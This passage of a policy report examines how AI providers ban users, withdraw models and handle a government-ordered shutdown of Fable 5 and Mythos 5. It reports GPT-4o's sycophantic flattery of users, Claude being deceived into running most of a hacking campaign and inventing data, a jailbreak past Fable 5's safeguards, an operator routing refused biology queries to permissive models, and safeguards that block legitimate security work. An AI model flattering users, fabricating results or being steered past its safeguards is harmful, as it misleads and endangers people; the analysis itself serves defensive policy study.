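But the restrictions had failed on the first day. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the announcement. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks, and it still had access when the story broke. Anthropic was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems and, according to Tech Brew (2026), had found no evidence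 that its own systems were affected.

The reports describe people using the hosted model, so Anthropic could still cut them off. But that power was useless for two weeks, apparently because the company did not know they were there. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His further claim that China must already have got in is a guess.

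The forum group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, did, which casts some doubt on the idea that a company can pick the right defenders by itself. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run such projects in the medium term.

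### Identity checks and access tiers

OpenAI let in more people through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began early in 2026 and is now called Daybreak Trusted Access. The programme checks who users are and gives those who pass stricter checks a model that refuses fewer security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's short list of organisations. Anthropic has since moved towards this broader access, expanding its Cyber Verification Program in October and starting to move Glasswing members into the program's top tier.

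| Tier, late 2026 | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
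| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Advanced authorised security tests |

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires individuals to show government photo ID and sometimes to take a live selfie. Firms that test other companies' security need evidence such as a professional accreditation. Anthropic now reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government, which may not reassure foreign applicants. At OpenAI, even Daybreak Red members need separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model.

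Different tiers can use the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, for vetted users, and Fable 5.2, for everyone else, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic can therefore withdraw access to a dangerous capability while keeping the model available, but anyone who stole the weights could ignore the tiers.

Defenders complain that these safeguards also stop legitimate work. When Fable 5 came out in June, an Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards would catch some legitimate security work. Both companies still warn approved users to expect some refusals. Anthropic has responded by widening the programme, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. These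 measures help defenders who pass the checks, but late in the year high demand kept Red Team applicants waiting longer than the two-week target.

Independent researchers can now apply for Defense Access, but it only relaxes safeguards for security work, which gives them far less than the inspection of a model's inner workings that Shevlane had in mind. Even government testers depend on Anthropic's cooperation. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had, for the first time, left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of one of its models.

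Users lose some privacy when providers monitor them. Anthropic keeps data from use of Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and OpenAI does not exempt Daybreak users from data retention by default. This is a real worry for security teams, because their prompts may describe unfixed holes in their own systems. Shevlane suggested that providers could monitor use in ways that protect privacy. Anthropic is preparing a version in which automated checks run on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, but it was not yet generally available in early December. Selling through another company's cloud can weaken oversight. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic restricts the programme there to customers that already have an exemption from data retention.

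Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's special access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant keeps the generally available models and can reapply after seven days, but the programme's public guide describes no appeal for a customer that loses its place. If an organisation on the developer platform exceeds its tier's user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. OpenAI will remove a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027 and has told customers to move to another model before then. Mythos 5 customers had no such notice in June 2026, when they lost the model because of a government order rather than their own conduct.

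## How providers have cut off users and withdrawn models

Providers usually cut users off without a government order. They close the accounts of users who break their rules, and withdraw models that are faulty or that they want to replace. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update within days, but a few months later it tried to retire a model that people liked and had to bring it back.

### Withdrawing a flattering update

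On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

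OpenAI monitored the update for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The first fix came about three days after the rollout began, and the old version was fully back after about five.

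OpenAI spent most of that time noticing the problem and deciding what to do. It could have acted earlier, because some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

Those users were unreliable at flagging this fault. OpenAI suspects that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. People who enjoy agreement will probably also approve of an overly agreeable model in a trial. In the formula for harm averted, d (the chance that the provider notices and acts) may well be lower when users enjoy the harmful behaviour.

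The update was also easy to withdraw, because OpenAI had the previous version ready and hardly anyone could have come to depend on the new one in four days.

### Retiring a model people liked

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which upset many users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes crediting GPT-4o with helping its writer through anxiety and depression. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on Sunday 10 August to bring the model back, and by Tuesday he had announced its return (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). Paying customers got it as a standard option, and Altman promised them plenty of notice before any later removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). He later admitted that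 the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, 2025).

OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users fifteen days' notice. By then the company had made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. For scale, 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 would have been half a million people. Business customers kept the model inside their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The February retirement did not affect the API, so companies could still build products with GPT-4o.

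The August reversal shows that paying customers can quickly make a provider reverse a model's withdrawal, even when it has a newer model to offer them. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to hesitate once other products depended on a model, but here much of the resistance came from individuals who were fond of one. OpenAI had not presented the removal as a safety measure, so it had little to lose by reversing it, and the episode does not show that the company would restore a model it considered dangerous.

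OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among the risks of a sycophantic model. If a provider withdrew a model for that reason, the people most at risk would probably protest the loudest. OpenAI found it easier to withdraw a model once it had given users an acceptable replacement. Good substitutes therefore make a provider more willing to use an off switch, because honest users lose less, but they also make the switch less valuable, because malicious users can move to a substitute too.

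### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities, and published the case in November.

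The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. They had told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The volume of activity eventually exposed them, but Anthropic acknowledged that the deception went undetected long enough for them to launch the campaign.

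In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, and the human operator spent no more than ten minutes on it. In another, copying and sorting the contents of a database took two to six hours. At that pace, a successful attack could go from the first scan to a stolen database in a working day, whereas the investigation lasted ten days.

Anthropic did not publish when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out r, the share of the harm still to come when the provider acted. By then the hackers had clearly done some of the harm. They had taken passwords and internal data, and in the database example Claude had created a hidden account they could use to return. They also appear to have handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. Closing the Claude accounts would not have shut those teams out. The victims had to do that themselves,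 so Anthropic's warnings to them may have been worth as much as the bans.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators, such as network addresses or samples of the attackers' code. Without them, other organisations could not check Anthropic's claims or search their own systems for the same intruders. Some researchers also doubted that the attack was as autonomous or new as Anthropic claimed. The hackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and Anthropic conceded that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work. The company also had a commercial interest in the story, since its report recommended AI for defence. Still, it had direct records of what the accounts did, and the main facts about the bans do not depend on how much of the work Claude did alone.

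### What a ban interrupts

Many attackers need a model only for preparation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had been used to develop malware, which keeps working after the account is gone. Only 54 had been used for lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from one machine to others inside a network. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had detailed records of them, so the proportions may not hold for all banned users.

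Cutting off access may now disrupt more attackers than it used to. Guru and colleagues scored each account for risk, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More attackers were using the model during live operations, when losing access would interrupt them. But better detection may explain part of the rise, because Anthropic can only count the attackers it catches.

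Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail about individual cases and often includes the technical indicators that critics said were missing the year before. Its information about timing is still incomplete.

| Operation | What is known about timing | What the ban left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Data thieves linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | About three weeks of attacks using one stolen key | Stolen data, more than a terabyte of it from one technology provider |
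| A lone French-speaking political hacker | A month on stolen keys in spring 2026 | Personal records, some of them searchable by name on the dark web |
| Dating apps with AI personas | At least two weeks in April 2026 | Human staff who had played some of the matches |
| A weapons group in northern Yemen | Ban came after a rocket test that apparently failed | Simulation tools that work offline, without Claude |
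| A platform for monitoring social media in Iran and the Gulf | Ban came in June 2026, at the pilot stage | No known use of the later stages against real targets |

The dating apps are the clearest case of harm that depends on the model continuing to run. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who paid to continue conversations they believed were with humans. Claude ran about three in four profiles in the feed. If the operator loses access to Claude, those profiles stop replying unless the operator can connect another model. The political hacker had already got into at least 14 organisations and copied their data. Anthropic could stop the hacker from using Claude to attack more organisations, but the ban did not help the donors and party members whose records had already leaked.

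The first two cases lasted for weeks partly because the attackers used stolen API keys. An API key is a secret string of characters that identifies the customer sending a request. A thief with one can run a model at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. The political hacker rotated among several keys, mixing his requests with those of the real owners. To stop this, the provider has to separate the thief's requests from the customer's or cancel the key, and cancelling it also cuts off the customer until it gets a new one. The same report describes breaches that took two or three hours, so a thief could do a great deal of damage with a key that works for three weeks.

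Providers often get more warning of influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. An AI provider may see such a campaign while the operators are still writing the posts, whereas a social media company usually sees it once the posts are circulating. Anthropic banned the account of a French advertising firm that had supplied about 70 fake news sites. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but few real people seemed to be reading them.

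Even so, providers miss misuse that they could in principle see. A Chinese state security office used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents, and Anthropic admitted that in one of three related cases the model had complied over many sessions and no safeguard had stopped it. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group. Some customers also have agreements under which their prompts are not stored, and one banned operator used a service with such an agreement to hide what its users were asking.

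### Malware that calls a model

Most of the attackers above used a model to write programs or run an attack, but some malware contacts a model by itself while running on a victim's computer. Google's threat intelligence group described two examples in November 2025. PROMPTFLUX, which was still experimental, prompted Google's hosted model Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so antivirus software would not recognise it. PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, queried a model for the commands it needed to gather information from an infected machine.

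Both programs had to send an API key with each request, and the company running the model could cancel the key. The program might still be on the victim's machine, but it would get no more answers. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, explains that defenders can also look for this kind of malware by searching suspicious files for such keys.

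The attackers seem to have expected some cancellations. SentinelLABS counted 284 different keys across its samples of PROMPTSTEAL. A program with spare keys can carry on after a company cancels one, so defenders have to find and cancel them all, which is quite practical once they have a sample.

The PROMPTSTEAL malware used a version of Qwen, a model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published for anyone to download. The malware called a copy hosted through Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could cut off its access. Attackers using an open model can avoid being cut off this way only if they also arrange to run the model themselves.

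In August 2025, the security company ESET found PromptLock and took it for a new kind of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It was a prototype by researchers at New York University. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI had released for download, and ran without a key from OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have stopped the program if criminals had used it.

An attacker who doesn't rely on a provider needs a machine to run the model. Many victims' machines would be too weak to run a language model or would slow down noticeably. The attacker can put the model on a separate server instead, but then the malware has to reach that server over the network. Defenders who discover the address can block it, though the attacker can start again elsewhere with the same weights.

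Legitimate-looking software can be built with a hosted model and then run on local ones. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system for monitoring the roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had removed the step that required a warrant. The finished system uses language models on local machines. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the company acknowledged that the ban did not affect the system already in use. By the time Anthropic acted, k in the formula (the share of harmful use that runs on copies the provider can stop) had fallen to zero for that system.

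### Where banned users go

Nobody appears to have measured how many banned users carry on with another model, or how much of the harm resumes when they do. A provider knows that a banned user has come back only if it catches them again. It can't tell whether the others gave up, returned undetected or switched to a model on a private machine. The known cases therefore show that people sometimes carry on, but not how often.

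The best-documented case began in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's automated filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that might make it more transmissible. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that resold AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve. The company banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the network that disguised where the requests came from.

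The ban and the filter each worked as designed, but the operator got round both. It was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers continued to reach Claude through other companies. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and it wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude by mistake. The chikungunya project also continued, and Claude helped edit its research papers.

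Other operators prepare for bans. The person behind a fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and companies that copy Claude's abilities keep large pools of spare accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after the company disrupted it. This time it was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models. In 2026 OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had come back to ChatGPT, and the tip led Anthropic to someone using Claude to produce a network of fake political posts in Kenya. The companies did not say whether that person had moved to Claude because of a ban or had been using both models all along.

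There is also some evidence of people turning to local models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same person later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The progress reports described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models, especially Chinese models, running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI banned the account, but most of the larger effort had never depended on OpenAI.

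But a substitute may be less capable than the original. A researcher outside the US who was planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones, and the company judged that most of the help from those models was clerical. If that is right, a user who switches to a weaker model can continue working but do less harm. In the formula, s, the share of the stopped harm that resumes, could then be well below 1 even if every banned user found another model. However, Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and the gap between strong and weak models may not last.

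Some operators also keep using hosted models when they have local ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write posts and draw cartoons criticising American technology policy. They did so even though they had to disguise their location and the strategy that OpenAI had uncovered in February favoured running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. OpenAI could not tell why they had chosen ChatGPT. They may have found it better or more convenient, or they may have been contractors who did not follow the strategy. If they chose it for its quality, the ban will have hindered them, though probably not much, because their campaign consisted of short comments and cartoons.

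## The eighteen-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two models, which forced the company to withdraw them although it wanted to keep them running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. It applied only to foreigners, but everyone lost access to Fable 5 for eighteen days and to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

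### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with two sets of safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing had access to the less restricted Mythos 5. A week earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary review of new models before release and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

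On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said that at 1 pm on Friday, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not do so, and the formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, quoted by News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

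Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. As the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out, users can easily disguise where they are, and the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about Fable 5's "continued unavailability" (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Some web pages wrongly report that the models came back that day. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 organisations, among them federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right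 to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back for users worldwide on 1 July.

### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, a Trump adviser who used to run the administration's AI policy, defended the order on X the next day. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises his post. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon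 to be serious. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level.

Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later reviewed the Amazon report with the government and published its findings in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same exploit code.

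The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic did keep the model up when officials asked the company to take it down, and explained that it thought the finding was minor. The remaining dispute is over whether officials gave the company a fair chance to respond and how dangerous the bypass was.

The public evidence about the danger favours Anthropic, though nearly all of it comes through Anthropic. The company showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing unit, tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government has published no technical findings of its own. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief,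 wrote in Transformer that the administration had told its testing unit to stop publishing while the order was carried out.

The tests on weaker models also address only part of the government's worry. They show that what Amazon's researchers extracted was commonplace, but the bypass might in principle have unlocked more than the researchers tried to get. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that testers who spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release never found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

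The White House may have had another motive. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that officials there also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and feared the group would copy the model's abilities. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If this concern was a large part of the reason, showing that Kimi could reproduce Amazon's results would not have settled the matter.

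### What the shutdown achieved

The shutdown succeeded in cutting off access to the models. Anthropic's notice, reproduced in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), went up about three and a half hours after the order arrived. Amazon, which also sells access to Claude through its cloud, followed roughly half an hour later. According to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon revoked both models for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. In the formula for harm averted, k was close to 1, because nobody outside Anthropic and its cloud partners is known to have had a working copy.

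The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. Amazon's researchers found the bypass before Anthropic's monitoring did. That is a mildly discouraging sign for d, the chance that a provider notices a problem and acts on it unprompted. It is hard to estimate r, the share of harm still to come when the model was switched off, because nobody has publicly linked the bypass to an attack. The model had been out for only three days, so most of any harm would still have been ahead.

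The shutdown did worst on s, the share of stopped harm that resumes elsewhere. For the results in the Amazon report, s was probably close to 1, because anyone who wanted them could have used GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, which both stayed online, or downloaded Kimi K2.7.

Fable 5's other abilities were harder to replace. On SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models fix real problems in software projects, it scored 80.3%, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that the Chinese company Z.ai released within days of the order, scored 62.1%, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, as corsummit (2026) reported. Fable 5's 18-point lead over GLM-5.2 is large, but the test measures programming rather than hacking. When Fable 5's filters caught a request for help with hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. An attacker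 without a jailbreak therefore got Opus 4.8's help before the shutdown and could still get it afterwards.

An attacker with a jailbreak good enough to reach the full abilities of Mythos would have lost more. Krikorian granted that the week's Chinese releases, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, had not been shown to match Mythos. He thought an export control could provide "friction and time", which is probably the best argument for the shutdown, though it also slowed defenders for those eighteen days.

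The most concrete safety improvement was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic trained it during the shutdown, and it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which is a noticeable drawback in a fix for a method that yielded nothing special. The fix does not show that the shutdown was necessary, because Anthropic could have trained the classifier with the model still running, though Sacks could fairly reply that Anthropic built it only after the government forced it to act.

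### Where users went

One analyst's blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), measured how usage changed on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. It counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM) | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before release | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
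| 9–15, release and shutdown | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% |

The numbers support a weaker claim than the post's conclusion that GLM had taken Anthropic's share. Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but the peak was the week in which Fable 5 came out. Compared with the week before the release, its share fell only 1.5 points, and its traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion because the whole market was growing.

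The zeros for GLM also look wrong. In the post's own daily figures, the older GLM-5.1 processed about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of all traffic, so the table seems to count only GLM-5.2. GLM's real gain was probably a little over five percentage points.

Developers could have switched to GLM-5.1 the morning after the shutdown, but the daily figures show that its traffic stayed below normal for three days, including the Monday. It then jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. This suggests that users switched more because a new, cheap model had arrived than because of the shutdown. Nobody can tell from these data how fast GLM-5.2 would have grown if Fable 5 had stayed up.

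OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because the service is designed to make switching between models easy. A company that has built its product around Claude would switch more slowly. The data contain nothing about malicious users, whose behaviour matters most for s.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, revised its predictions for Anthropic a few days into the shutdown but hardly changed its revenue forecast for May 2027. Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on Opus and Sonnet models that the order did not cover. But FutureSearch cut its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's stock market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, because investors now knew that the government could switch off the company's best product.

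### Costs to defenders and customers

The loudest complaints came from people who protect computer systems. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 security leaders, by SC Media's count, backed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who led the letter, told Axios that the Chinese were stockpiling flaws and that shutting down America's best tools then was "absolutely foolish" (Axios, 2026, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*).

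How much defenders lost in the eighteen days is uncertain. Krikorian wrote that Firefox's developers had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of Mythos Preview. But he also wrote that by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and only 97 had been patched. With about 94% of those flaws still unpatched, a pause in finding new ones may have done little harm in the short run. The pause did more harm to teams that used the model to write and check repairs, and to anyone in the middle of responding to an attack.

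The shutdown hurt foreign defenders most. The European Union had obtained access to Mythos earlier in June, after weeks of talks. The partial clearance on 26 June covered only American organisations, and when the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

One ordinary customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business, a strong claim about a model that had been on sale for three days. The research firm Forrester thought the direct losses were limited, because few companies had had time to build Fable 5 deeply into their work. The same order a year after release could have done much more damage. Customers could also switch to Opus 4.8, and O'Brien and colleagues had recommended arranging this kind of fallback in advance.

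### Foreign control of hosted AI

The shutdown's brevity did little to reassure governments outside the US. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The EU said the episode underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", Asianet Newsable reported. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, concluded that access to American AI had become a foreign policy tool that Washington could use against allies' wishes, leaving them no meaningful recourse.

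The US government has the same worry about its own suppliers. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their missions depended on. Just Security pointed out that Washington then had Anthropic disable AI systems that allied governments depended on.

Holding a model locally is the obvious protection against having it switched off from abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists announcements that followed the order. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a system as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to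 use open-weight models to "control their fate".

Graylin and Rosenwasser insist that none of the first three was a coincidence. The marketing may not have been, but Z.ai and Rio can hardly have built their models in the few days after the order. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were already building national models on Qwen. The shutdown gave an existing trend a good slogan and may have sped it up, but no one has yet measured by how much.

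If the shutdown did speed up the move to local models, it also made the switch less effective for next time. Every government or company that moves to a local model to escape Washington's control also escapes the provider's control, including monitoring and account bans that have nothing to do with export law, and this lowers k. Most who leave for this reason are honest users, so the immediate loss of safety is small. But their demand helps fund better open models, which anyone can download, including people who would misuse them.

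### Whether remote use is an export

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. The department normally lists controlled items by category. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The department instead used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the choice of rule odd because the letter cited a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet applied to foreigners from every country.

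It is less clear whether a person abroad who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and Fable 5's users saw its answers but never its weights or code. The regulations also recognise a "deemed export", in which releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But in 2016 the department explained that the mere ability to access a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

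The government could reply that access to a model amounts to release because users can copy the model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers (distillation). *Harvard Law Review* compares this to object code, a form in which companies often distribute programs and which machines can run but people can't easily read. An expert can laboriously work out the source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make access to object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access to a model one.

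Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered a different theory, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled information. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. Users do receive the model's answers, so this theory avoids the problem about release. However, the letter controlled whole models rather than particular answers. To justify this, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block dangerous answers, which is the point the two sides disagreed about.

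Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible on its face. It was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but this would have justified only a small part of the order. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. That also doesn't help the government's case, because House members evidently thought existing law did not clearly cover such use.

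Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute allowed the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. In late July, Rasser (2026) still described the legal question as unsettled in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

### Proposals for a statutory process

In the statement announcing the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a law that sets out a transparent, fair and clear process "grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing of models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some critics therefore had little sympathy, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, who blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the shutdown.

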